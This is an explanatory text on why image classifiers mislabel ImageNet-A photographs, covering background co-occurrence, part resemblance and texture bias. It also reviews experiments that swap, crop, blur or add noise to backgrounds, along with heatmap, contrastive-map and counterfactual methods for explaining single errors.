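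Of these structures, only the feeder has been counted in the training photographs, by Neuhaus and colleagues. For the others, one would have to count how many training photographs of nails show wood, or how many of harvestmen show grass. The harvestman count matters more here, because part resemblance becomes the better explanation only if radiating lines are rare in the training photographs.

The remaining pictures fit neither cause well. Hendrycks and colleagues see the two dragonflies as signs that networks rely too heavily on colour and texture. In the supplement, they support the point about colour with a small experiment. A classifier labelled one photograph "banana" with high confidence, but gave the correct answer when they changed its colours. This is better evidence than a heatmap because they altered one property and the answer changed, but it doesn't show whether the important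 colour was on the object or in the background.

The alligator's label changed erratically from one frame to the next, and the classifier labeled other pictures of it swimming "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". These classes have little in common, so it is hard to name a single misleading structure. Perhaps no class had strong evidence. Several logits would then be close together, and small changes in the water could determine which was highest.

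### How the selection limits the evidence

ImageNet-A can't show how often classifiers make these mistakes, because the researchers kept only photographs that classifiers got wrong. The 2% accuracy results from that choice, and the network would do far better on a random sample of photographs from the same websites.

The dragonfly numbers don't give an error rate for ResNet-50 either. The 8,925 photographs kept from the original 81,413, or 11%, are those that both networks got wrong on all ten crops, so many that they got wrong only once or twice are missing. Pictures with a wrong user label, or with a dragonfly too small to see, would easily meet that condition, and the researchers removed them only in the last step, when they were choosing good examples rather than counting. Even a correct error rate would include mistakes that had nothing to do with the background.

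The limit of 15 also means that the number of harvestman errors in ImageNet-A doesn't show whether they are common or rare compared with other errors. If the networks had confused 500 ladybugs with harvestmen and only 15 with some other class, the shortlist would contain 15 of each.

The ten crops probably also shifted the selection toward busy backgrounds. In the invented example of the beetle on a shrub, the prediction is "beetle" whenever the beetle fills 4 cells and the twigs fill fewer than 8. One such crop would have been enough for the researchers to discard the photograph. A photograph was more likely to be kept if misleading material surrounded a small object on all sides, because every crop would then include some of that material. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) names large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds as an important reason the set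 is so hard, and the next section covers experiments that crop or blur them. The backgrounds may well matter, but the selection method could have made them matter more in ImageNet-A than elsewhere.

The graduate students checked that each picture was valid and contained only one of the classes, which rules out many errors caused by a second object or a wrong label. The choice of 200 classes also excludes many confusions between look-alike species. This selection should leave a higher share of errors with other causes, including misleading backgrounds, which makes the examples more useful for studying them.

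The causes are the researchers' interpretation of pictures and heatmaps, and people easily find a likeness once they know the wrong answer. Someone who has just read "harvestman" will notice thin lines in the picture, but might have noticed a round dark shape if the answer had been "bowling ball". In a fairer test, people would mark the misleading structure before learning the classifier's prediction, or researchers would compare the lines in these pictures with those in ladybug photographs that the network classified correctly.

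### Textures from other classes

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) offer a rival explanation of the errors on ImageNet-A and include measurements. They argue that classifiers mislabel these photographs because the images contain textures, or repeated patterns, that the network associates with other classes. They had noticed that the photographs ResNet-50 mistook for honeycombs had very similar patterns, even though the labelled objects had nothing to do with honeycombs.

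They began with textures alone. From an existing collection they took 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, such as grids, and ran them through ImageNet classifiers. More than 25,000 of the pictures, about 7%, received some object class with a confidence above 96%. The researchers then computed a score, the Texture Association Value (TAV), for every pair of a texture *i* and a class *j*:

TAVᵢⱼ = PTᵢⱼ × (1 − THᵢ) × POᵢⱼ × (1 − OHⱼ)

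- PTᵢⱼ is the share of pictures of texture *i* that the classifier assigns to class *j*.
- POᵢⱼ is the share of texture *i* among all the texture pictures that the classifier assigns to class *j*.
- THᵢ is the entropy of the predictions for texture *i*. Entropy measures how widely something is spread, and it is 0 if all the pictures of that texture receive the same class.
- OHⱼ is the entropy of class *j* over the textures. It is 0 if only one texture ever leads to that class.

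Suppose the classifier assigns 400 of 1,000 grid pictures to "window screen", along with 100 pictures of other textures. PT is then 400/1,000 = 0.4 and PO is 400/500 = 0.8, so their product is 0.32. The entropy terms adjust this product so that the score is high only when a texture and a class are associated mainly with each other. In the actual results, grids were strongly associated with window screens, and waffled textures with waffle irons.

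Hoak and colleagues identify the texture in an ordinary photograph by comparing the classifier's probabilities for that photograph with each texture's row of scores. They assign the texture whose row has the most similar proportions. Ten graduate students checked the method on photographs from ImageNet's validation set by choosing from four textures for each photograph. Their choices matched the method's in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

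The researchers then compared the usual texture of each class with the texture they had assigned to each ImageNet-A photograph. In more than 90% of the photographs, the assigned texture differed from the usual texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it matched the usual texture of the predicted class but not that of the true class. The main results are for ResNet-50, but seven other networks gave similar results. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias causes the networks' errors on ImageNet-A.

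These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method infers the texture from the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a ladybug a probability of 0.7 for "harvestman", 0.1 for "ladybug" and 0.2 for one other class. Suppose also that a lined texture is associated only with "harvestman" and a spotted texture only with "ladybug". On Hoak and colleagues' measure, where 1 means identical proportions, the photograph scores 0.95 for the lined texture and 0.14 for the spotted one. The method would assign the lined texture even if the picture contained no lines and the classifier had made its mistake for another reason.

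One would also expect almost any error to produce a texture mismatch with the true class. Hoak and colleagues calculate that, with 56 textures and 1,000 classes, each texture is the usual one for about 18 classes. If the classes were spread evenly, a wrong class picked at random would differ in texture from the true class about 98% of the time. The observed figure of more than 90% is no higher than that. It is consistent with few of the errors being confusions between close relatives, such as two kinds of shark, whose textures Hoak and colleagues would expect to match.

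The ten students' check doesn't remove the problem, because they judged photographs from the ordinary validation set. A network such as ResNet-50 classifies most of these correctly, so the check is weak evidence about photographs that the network gets wrong. Agreement was also above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed", less than random guessing would give. Of the textures whose results the researchers discuss, "cobwebbed" looks most like a spray of thin lines, so the method seems least reliable for textures that resemble twigs. A better test would have people name the textures in ImageNet-A photographs without seeing the classifier's answer.

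The experiment with textures alone avoids this circularity, and its result is more convincing. The pictures contained no objects, yet thousands of them were confidently labeled as objects. A pattern alone can therefore make a classifier predict a class, and a background covered in that pattern might too.

The texture and part-resemblance explanations overlap, because in both, something in the picture looks like something the network learned from another class. A dense spray of twigs, for example, is both a repeated pattern and a set of leg-like lines, and a network could respond to either. Texture also overlaps with co-occurrence, since a network can learn a bark pattern from the trees around an animal. The texture scores can't separate these cases, because they show only that a pattern leads to a class. They also apply to the whole photograph, so they don't show whether the pattern is on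 the object or behind it.

The texture and part-resemblance explanations differ most clearly for a single background structure. One twig with two or three side shoots hardly forms a texture, but it might still be mistaken for part of a harvestman. If such a twig changed the prediction, part resemblance would explain the error better than texture.

In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training on repainted ImageNet photographs made ResNet-50 rely more on shape. Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs, and these did only slightly better on ImageNet-A. If texture caused most of the errors, we would expect a larger improvement. Repainting changes surfaces but leaves many outlines in place, so a network could still mistake one thin line for another. The result doesn't rule out texture, because the networks may still have relied heavily on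 it after training that included ordinary photographs.

A more direct test would rearrange the lines in the ladybug picture so that they no longer spread out from a centre, while keeping their number and thickness. This would remove the likeness to a harvestman but leave the texture much the same. If the classifier still predicted "harvestman", texture would be the better explanation. If it predicted "ladybug" instead, the arrangement of the lines must have mattered.

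## Tests that remove or swap the background

A heatmap on an ImageNet-A photograph can suggest that the background misled a classifier, but checking this requires a second version of the picture with the same object and different surroundings. Researchers have made such versions by pasting objects onto new backgrounds, cropping or blurring the surroundings, and adding noise to either the object or the background. If the prediction changes while the object stays the same, the background contributed to the original prediction.

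### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* introduced ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The researchers used broad classes because they needed photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle that someone has drawn around the object, and most single ImageNet classes had too few. Each broad class has 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs.

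A program called GrabCut traced the outline of each object so that the researchers could cut it out. To get backgrounds without objects, they deleted everything inside the bounding box and filled the hole with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the picture. They chose not to let a neural network fill the hole, because a network might have learned that an insect is the best thing to put in the missing part of a flower. They then pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of its own class, and onto one from a class picked at random. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets:

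background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds

Comparing two sets of pasted pictures matters because pasting lowers accuracy by itself. The results for two versions of ResNet-50 show how much.

| Training set | Unaltered photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
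| A larger set with the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Moving objects to another background of the same class lowered the accuracy of the version trained on ImageNet by about 14 points, more than twice the background gap. Comparing random backgrounds with unaltered photographs would therefore have greatly overstated the background's influence.

The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for five trained on the larger nine-class set. It is unclear why ImageNet training makes networks less dependent on backgrounds. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more photographs hardly changed it.

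The gap combines two effects, since a random background removes helpful cues and may also add misleading ones. The same researchers also tested objects on plain black, which roughly separates the two. The ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set classified 84.1% of these images correctly. Compared with black, same-class backgrounds raised accuracy by about 6 points and random ones lowered it by about 8.5. These figures are approximate because black surroundings are unusual, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from misleading backgrounds.

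### Backgrounds that lead to "insect"

The researchers also searched for the backgrounds most likely to cause errors. They removed the insects from insect photographs and pasted objects from the other eight classes onto the backgrounds. A few backgrounds caused many more errors than the rest. The most effective one made the ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set classify 52% of the objects as insects. For 66.55% of the objects, at least one insect background caused this error.

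Across all nine classes, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts even if only one background from a large collection causes the error. It doesn't measure how often the network misclassifies ordinary photographs.

Something in those backgrounds was strong evidence for "insect" to the classifier, even when the foreground object was a dog or a vehicle. The researchers did not test which parts of the backgrounds mattered, so the 52% could reflect co-occurrence, resemblance to insect parts, or both.

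A network trained on the smaller nine-class set misclassified about 14% of unaltered test photographs. In about 3% of the photographs, it gave the whole picture the same wrong label as the background alone, but recognised the object when it was placed on a random background. Misleading backgrounds would therefore account for roughly a fifth of the network's errors. Backgrounds helped far more often than they hurt, since the network needed them to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly.

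The 3% figure can't be used as an estimate for classifiers with 1,000 classes. ImageNet-9 puts beetles and mantises in one class, so a beetle mistaken for a mantis because of some twigs would count as correct. It has no class for harvestmen, because they are arachnids.

Training on random backgrounds made a network rely less on backgrounds but also made it considerably less accurate on unaltered photographs. It correctly classified 71.5% of objects on random backgrounds, compared with 53.6% for a network trained on unaltered photographs. On unaltered test photographs, its accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the other network. When given only a background, it did little better than guessing.

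This training could in principle help with both causes, because it also places twigs behind dogs and vehicles. The published results don't show whether the network stopped treating leg-like lines as evidence for an insect.

### Object size and position

In the invented example of the beetle on a shrub, the twigs determined the classifier's answer because they filled more of the picture. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used real photographs to test the effect of object size. They cut out the rectangle around each object and used a program to fill the hole in the background. They then pasted the object at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto its original background or a random one.

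The results for objects in the centre come from ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network that classified 85.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

| Share of the picture that the object fills | Original background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 points |
| 9/64 (about 1/7) | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 points |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 points |

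Shrinking the object from a quarter to a sixteenth of the picture more than tripled the effect of changing the background. The object's position mattered less than its size. When Fatima and colleagues moved the smallest objects from the centre to the corner, accuracy on random backgrounds fell from 20.2% to 15.0%.

Small objects also have less detail, which could explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because accuracy was much higher when the same small objects appeared on their original backgrounds. With suitable training, a network could also recognise many of them on random backgrounds. After ResNet-50 trained on equal numbers of pictures for each object size, position and type of background, its accuracy for the smallest objects in the centre of random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%.

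One of the pictures shows a small stick insect outdoors. The original ResNet-50 labelled it "whiptail", a lizard, and a version trained mainly to handle larger objects on their own backgrounds labelled it "partridge". Fatima and colleagues found that most training photographs of both classes had similar surroundings, which makes co-occurrence the more likely explanation. But they did not count particular structures in these photographs or test whether anything in the scene looked like part of a lizard or a bird.

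### Cropping and blurring the photographs in ImageNet-A

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* applied cropping to ImageNet-A. The researchers first made heatmaps for 100 of its photographs. In about 70% of the photographs that the network misclassified, the areas that mattered for the wrong answer did not overlap the object.

Two of their examples look like cases of background resemblance. The network labelled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with a probability of 0.728, compared with 0.0007 for "lynx", and the bridge was prominent on the heatmap. It labelled a garter snake beside stony ground "stone wall". Planks on a bridge look much like the slats of a bench, and stones on the ground look like stones in a wall. However, the heatmaps don't show which property of the planks or stones mattered. Lynxes and snakes may also rarely appear in such places in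 the training photographs, which could also explain the errors.

To reduce the influence of the background, the researchers used object detectors. A detector proposes rectangles that may contain an object and classifies the contents of each. The researchers labeled the whole photograph with the class of the rectangle that had the highest confidence score. This is close to keeping only the strongest cell for each class, and under that rule the beetle in the earlier example would have scored higher than the twigs.

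Detectors scored higher than the corresponding classifiers in every comparison. At the same image size, ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 7.4% as a classifier and 22.3% in a detector. The best result, 53.95%, came from a detector that used EfficientNet-B7 to classify the contents of its rectangles. EfficientNet-B7 alone scored 44.7%, partly because it was trained on images altered to fool it, so the detector added about 9 points.

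Ten volunteers then cropped the photographs by hand. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2% and the strongest EfficientNet-B7's from 44.7% to 59.6%. Cropping also enlarges the object, because the crop has to fill the network's input. When the researchers kept the objects at nearly their original size, ResNet-50 reached 16.9%. They therefore attributed about 17 points of its gain mainly to removing the background and the other 8 to the larger object.

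The 17-point gain probably overstates the effect of removing the background. ResNet-50 started at zero because the selection had removed every photograph it classified correctly, so almost any change to the pictures could only raise its accuracy. The gains for networks that were not used in the selection are better evidence of the effect. But the best network still misclassified about 40% of the cropped photographs, so many of the errors on ImageNet-A have other causes or involve something inside the rectangle.

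Blurring changes the surroundings without changing the size of the object. *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention* (Marcinek, 2020), a small preprint, gives an example with a photograph of an ant. VGG-16's top five predictions for the original were "nail", "agama" (a lizard), "walking stick", "long-horned beetle" and "fox squirrel". After Marcinek blurred the background, "barn spider" came first and "ant" second, and "walking stick" was no longer in the top five.

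Marcinek doesn't say what was in the background, so it's only a guess that a twig behind the ant looked like a stick insect. He suggests more generally that the surroundings pointed to a different object. The new top answer, "spider", was still wrong. Ants and spiders both have thin legs, so the remaining confusion may have come from the ant itself.

The choice of what to blur is another problem. Marcinek added up the network's own heatmaps for its five highest-scoring classes and blurred everything outside the highlighted area. A twig that contributed strongly to "walking stick" would probably have been highlighted and stayed sharp, so the method could miss the structures that mislead the network most. A mask drawn by a person who hadn't seen the predictions would avoid this.

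Blurring the backgrounds of all 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A raised top-1 accuracy only slightly, and Marcinek considered the gain too small to confirm a trend. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, blurring lowered accuracy.

### Detectors that ignore the background

The detectors did well on ImageNet-A, but Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) found in *Natural Adversarial Objects* that locating the object does not solve the problem. They collected 7,934 ordinary photographs in which a detector had made confident mistakes. The detector had labels for only 80 everyday categories, and many of the objects belonged to none of them. For example, it labeled a shark an airplane and a moth an umbrella.

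One study used a second detector, Mask R-CNN, to cut out the object it was most confident about, then placed that object on six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The tested detector's confidence hardly changed for either difficult or ordinary photographs. It did not use the background even when that would have helped, for example by treating an "airplane" under water as unlikely.

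The errors came from inside the rectangle. Lau and colleagues point out that a shark's fin looks like the tail of an airplane, and that a flower's yellow petals look like a bunch of bananas. When a detector mistook a ceiling fan for an airplane, the heatmap highlighted the blades. In another test, the researchers swapped random patches within the rectangle until the object was barely recognisable by its shape. The detector still classified the shark as an airplane, with only modestly lower confidence, so it evidently relied on small parts and textures.

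These results are compatible with the gains on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues had attributed background errors to training that assigns one label to a whole picture. Detectors are trained with rectangles that mark where each object is, and the detector that Lau and colleagues tested made little use of anything outside those rectangles. Such training may therefore reduce errors caused by backgrounds that often appear with an object, but do little about errors caused by backgrounds that resemble its parts. The comparison is only suggestive, because the detectors and classifiers were trained on different photographs and categories.

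The test also leaves out twigs mistaken for an insect. Lau and colleagues used only backgrounds in which Mask R-CNN found no object with a probability above 0.1. This was a sensible way to avoid introducing a second object, but it would have excluded a forest picture if the detector mistook the branches for something else. A detector that ignores everything outside its bounding box could still draw a box around twigs and label them as an insect.

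### Adding noise to the object or the background

Adding random noise to one region leaves everything in its place and needs no pasting. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used this method on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, for which people had outlined the objects by hand. They measured accuracy with noise on the object and with noise on the background, and combined the two in a score called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

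RFS = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

- *a*_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background.
- *a*_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object.
- *ā* is the average of the two.

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average, so the score always lies between −1 and 1. If a network gets 90% right with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the average is 80% and the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the two accuracies were swapped, the score would be −0.5, meaning that noise on the background reduces accuracy more than noise on the object.

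On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. The main exceptions were birds and ships, for which background noise often did more damage. Moayeri and colleagues then looked for photographs in which the heatmap lay largely outside the object. For ships it fell on water and coasts, and for birds on twigs, branches and feeders. The network misclassified some of these photographs.

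Co-occurrence is again the natural explanation for the twigs. The heatmaps alone would not have shown how much the networks differed in their sensitivity to the background, because networks with very different scores on the noise test had heatmaps that overlapped with the object to about the same degree. For example, ResNets trained to resist deliberate attacks were much more sensitive to the background than ordinary ResNets, which surprised the researchers.

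Classifiers rely much more on the background in the 15 classes that Moayeri, Singla and Feizi selected for *Hard ImageNet* because of their misleading surroundings. These include "howler monkey", "hockey puck", "snorkel" and "horizontal bar". In an earlier project, people examined the five features that contributed most to each class's score in one network. For these 15 classes, none of the five was the object itself.

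The researchers removed the object by filling its outline with grey, filling the whole rectangle around it, or covering that rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the picture. With each method, DeiT, a vision transformer, still chose the original class out of 1,000 for more than half of the photographs. This happened several times less often for the more typical classes of RIVAL10. The RFS was also negative in many of the tests, so these networks often depended more on the surroundings than on the object.

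Most objects in these 15 classes are small or off-centre, which agrees with the results of Fatima and colleagues. Howler monkeys are an exception, because they fill more of the picture and are closer to the middle. Photographs usually show them in dense foliage, and Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the leaves and branches are easy for networks to recognise. Co-occurrence is the more likely cause, as with the capuchin errors in ImageNet-A.

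### Thin parts and the two causes

Thin objects are the hardest to cut out reliably. GrabCut can leave rough edges and traces of the old background, and the researchers behind ImageNet-9 checked only the test pictures by hand. Fatima and colleagues tried cutting along outlines drawn by a modern program, but found the outlines inaccurate for small, thin objects such as insects. ResNet-50's accuracy for the largest objects in the centre of random backgrounds was 31.3% with these outlines and 55.9% when they pasted whole rectangles instead.

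A harvestman's legs spread widely, so a rectangle around it is mostly background. Any twigs between the legs move with the animal to the new picture, and the test would count them as part of the object. If a tight outline cuts off the legs, the network loses real evidence for "harvestman". Either mistake could change the prediction and make the background seem more or less important than it is. Replacing the background with noise avoids pasting, but it still requires an outline accurate enough to separate legs from twigs.

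None of the tests described here separates the effect of part resemblance from that of co-occurrence. Replacing a shrub with a beach removes the leg-like lines along with the bark and leaves. The background gap could even exclude the effect of resemblance entirely. If leg-like lines were equally common behind every class, they would cause about as many errors on same-class backgrounds as on random ones, and the subtraction would cancel those errors out.

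The pictures in ImageNet-9 could still help to separate the causes. The search for the worst backgrounds counted an error only if the network predicted the background's original class, such as "insect" for a background from an insect photograph. One could instead look for backgrounds from vehicle or instrument photographs that lead to "insect". Few training photographs show insects in front of overhead cables or wire fences, so if such lines behind a car made a network predict "insect", resemblance would explain the error better than co-occurrence.

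## Explaining a single wrong prediction

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a beetle on twigs "mantis", and a person suspects the twigs caused the error. The person first has to show that the label depends on the twigs, and then find which property of the twigs matters. Swapping backgrounds across thousands of pictures can't settle this case, because the classifier may have made this particular mistake for another reason.

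### A heatmap for one class

One of the most popular ways to make a heatmap is the method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the last convolutional layer, the one with 49 cells in ResNet-50. For every detector and cell, it computes a gradient, which is the rate at which a class's logit would change if that response rose slightly. It averages the gradients over the cells to get one weight per detector, then adds up the weighted responses at each cell:

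*a*ₖₙ = (1/49) Σₚ ∂*f*ₖ/∂*h*ₙₚ

*M*ₖₚ = max(0, Σₙ *a*ₖₙ *h*ₙₚ)

- *h*ₙₚ is the response of detector *n* at cell *p*.
- ∂*f*ₖ/∂*h*ₙₚ is the gradient of the logit of class *k* with respect to that response.
- *a*ₖₙ is the weight of detector *n* for class *k*.
- *M*ₖₚ is the brightness of cell *p* on the map for class *k*.

The max sets negative values to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only the regions that raise the class score. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. ResNet-50 averages each detector over all cells just before computing the class scores, so a detector's gradient is the same at every cell. The map therefore shows each cell's share of the logit, as in the earlier formula, with negative shares set to zero.

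Such a map is coarse because each of its 49 cells corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so a single bright cell may contain a twig, a leaf and some sky. VGG-16 gives a finer map of 14 by 14 cells, but even that often locates objects badly. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted area in each of ImageNet's validation photographs. In about 26% of the photographs, VGG-16 named the right class but the box was wrong.

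A map for "mantis" alone can also mislead because one region may support both classes. Suppose the shrub in the invented example has leaves in ten more cells, and each cell adds 6 to both "mantis" and "beetle". The "mantis" map would be brightest on the leaves, at 6, compared with 4 on the twigs and 2 on the beetle. But the leaves raise both totals by 60, so the difference between the classes stays at 16 and the prediction doesn't change.

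### Mapping the difference between two scores

A contrastive map solves this problem by subtracting one class's map from the other's and keeping the negative values. In the example, each leaf cell gets 6 − 6 = 0, each twig cell 4 − 0 = 4, and each beetle cell 2 − 10 = −8. Only the twigs favour "mantis" over "beetle". The cells add up to 12 × 4 − 4 × 8 = 16, the difference between the two maps' totals.

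Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, make the same argument for classifiers in general. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes the feature's contribution to each class but doesn't change any prediction. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. Blurring the areas that counted against "albatross" on its map should have raised that class's probability, but the probability fell to 0.013. When a contrastive map was used to choose the areas, it rose to 0.835.

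With more than two classes, one has to decide what to subtract. Wang and Wang compare three options:

- Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all other classes. With 200 bird species, the average hardly differs from zero, so the result looks much like the ordinary map.
- Max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other class. It leaves out any third class that is also close.
- Weighted contrast, their own proposal, subtracts a weighted sum of all other maps, in which more probable classes have larger weights.

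The formula for weighted contrast is

*φ*ₜ − Σₛ *α*ₛ *φ*ₛ, with *α*ₛ = exp(*f*ₛ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Here *φ*ₜ is the map for the class in question, *s* and *j* run over all the other classes, and the weights *α*ₛ are a softmax over those classes' logits.

Nobody has to compute a thousand maps for this. Grad-CAM normally starts from the logit. Wang and Wang showed that starting from the probability gives the weighted contrast automatically, apart from a constant factor. The reason is that a small change in the detectors' responses changes the probability of class *t* by

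Δ*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ (1 − *p*ₜ) (Δ*f*ₜ − Σₛ *α*ₛ Δ*f*ₛ)

The second bracket is the same contrast as before, applied to changes in the logits.

They tested the maps on birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, using photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept the areas that counted for a class and blurred the rest. For birds, the runner-up's average share of the top two classes' combined probability began at 0.290. Keeping the areas that counted for the runner-up raised its share to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the weighted version. But keeping only the areas that counted against the runner-up on the ordinary map also raised the runner-up's share, to 0.418, so that map had not separated evidence for the runner-up from evidence against it.

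In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the bird experiment with their own code and got similar numbers, 0.461 and 0.759 from a starting value of 0.288. They also found an incorrect equation in the original article, and their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones. They were not surprised that the weighted maps did better, since the test measures probability and the weighted maps are derived from it. This makes the result weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests.

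The reproduction also found that when the runner-up's probability was below 0.1, keeping the supporting areas gave almost the same result with both maps, 0.981 and 0.979. In such photographs, many unlikely classes share the remaining probability, and their maps tend to cancel out. If the classifier is wrongly 99% sure of "mantis", weighted contrast may therefore show little more than the ordinary map. Subtracting only the "beetle" logit avoids this problem, and Eriksson and colleagues also see a use for comparing the wrong class directly with the correct one.

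They mention one photograph in which the contrastive map for the top class highlighted a few spots of background, which suggests that such maps can reveal errors like the one with the beetle. With a vision transformer, however, most of their Grad-CAM maps made no sense, which they attribute mainly to the way transformers mix information between distant patches. A different method, which follows the attention between patches back to the input, gave better maps.

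### What a bright twig leaves open

Even a perfect difference map would show only where the evidence is, not what it consists of. In the beetle example, a twig cell can supply the same 4 whether the cause is part resemblance or co-occurrence, so a heatmap can't distinguish between them.

An explanation may not even identify the region reliably. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with networks in which they had planted faults. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a cue to the training pictures of one class. They then added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that switched to the class with the cue, which they call the spurious score. A network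 counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue.

With both faulty and normal networks available, the researchers could check the explanations against known facts. Heatmaps revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and gave the network a picture containing the cue. They worked less well for the blurred background. Some heatmaps also highlighted a cue in networks that did not rely on it. On pictures without the cue, the methods did not reliably distinguish a faulty network from a normal one.

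Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants saw a heatmap, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible cues. Among those who had been warned, the only type that helped was one that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has named in advance, and it helped only when the cues were visible.

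This test did not include Grad-CAM among its heatmap methods, so the results may not carry over to it exactly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a score meant to be comparable across all types of explanation and reaches the milder conclusion that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

The beetle photograph is a favourable case by these standards because the twigs are visible, the person already suspects them, and the class they might support is known. In this situation, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making a heatmap for the class the suspected cue may favour, using a picture that contains the cue. False alarms are still possible, and someone who expects the twigs to light up will easily believe a map that highlights them. The spurious score is calculated by adding the cue and counting the changed answers, so it doesn't depend on how anyone reads a map.

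### Generating a picture that gets a different answer

A counterfactual image is a version of the photograph changed just enough to alter the prediction. Because the change is visible, the image can show what the classifier responds to, which a heatmap cannot. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) set three requirements for these images: the classifier must give the new class a high probability, the picture should look real, and it should stay close to the original.

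The method uses a diffusion model, a program that produces pictures by removing noise step by step. It adds noise to the photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, then has the model remove the noise. Each removal step also changes the picture to raise the probability of the chosen class and pulls it back toward the original. The diffusion model was trained without class labels, so it has no information of its own about what a mantis should look like.

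An ordinary classifier's gradient works poorly for this because it leads to tiny changes that fool the classifier but look meaningless to a person. Augustin and colleagues therefore took the gradient from a helper classifier trained to resist such changes, and rotated it until it lay within 30 degrees of the tested classifier's gradient. The pictures may therefore partly reflect what the helper has learned. Switching between three helpers made little difference, but all three were ImageNet classifiers and might share the same bias. The tested classifier does still give the new class a high probability in the finished picture.

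One method alters photographs to raise the probability a classifier gives to a chosen class. For "bee", it added features of flowers instead of a bee, to varying degrees in three classifiers. ImageNet's training photographs of bees often show flowers, usually much larger than the bee itself. Since a flower doesn't look like part of a bee, the natural explanation is that the two often appear together. The same explanation applies to "white shark", where the method added the bars of a diver's cage, and to "tench", where it added human hands and faces. For "tiger cat", it produced a tiger's face because ImageNet's training photographs of that class wrongly include tigers.

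For the beetle, one could start from a photograph of a beetle on bare sand and ask the method to change it so that the classifier predicts "mantis". If the method surrounded the beetle with twigs and left the animal alone, the classifier would evidently be treating twigs as evidence for "mantis". But if the method added thin lines touching the beetle's body, it could be hard to tell whether they were twigs or new legs. Starting from the original photograph and asking for "beetle" would be less informative, because the method could enlarge the beetle and leave the twigs in place.

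The pictures also vary in quality. Twenty machine-learning researchers compared versions made for a robust classifier and judged that 62.0% had meaningful features of the new class, 45.0% showed subtle but understandable changes, and 34.7% looked realistic. Augustin and colleagues report that some pictures are blurry and that the method can fail if the two classes are too different.

### Exchanging parts with correctly classified photographs

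In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) replace features in the network's last convolutional layer with features from photographs that the network classified correctly, so they don't need to generate pictures.

1. They weaken the features around one cell at a time and record how far the prediction drops. The cell with the largest drop is the most important.
2. They search the important cells of 20 correctly classified photographs for one that is similar to this cell but raises the score of the correct class.
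3. They put its features in place of the original ones and compute the prediction again.
4. They repeat this until the network gives the correct answer, or stop after 100 rounds.

Comparing the features before and after the exchange gives two maps, one of the regions that led to the wrong prediction and one of the regions that corrected it. In one example, a network had misclassified a cactus wren as a roadrunner. The first map highlighted the bird's head, and the second highlighted its feet.

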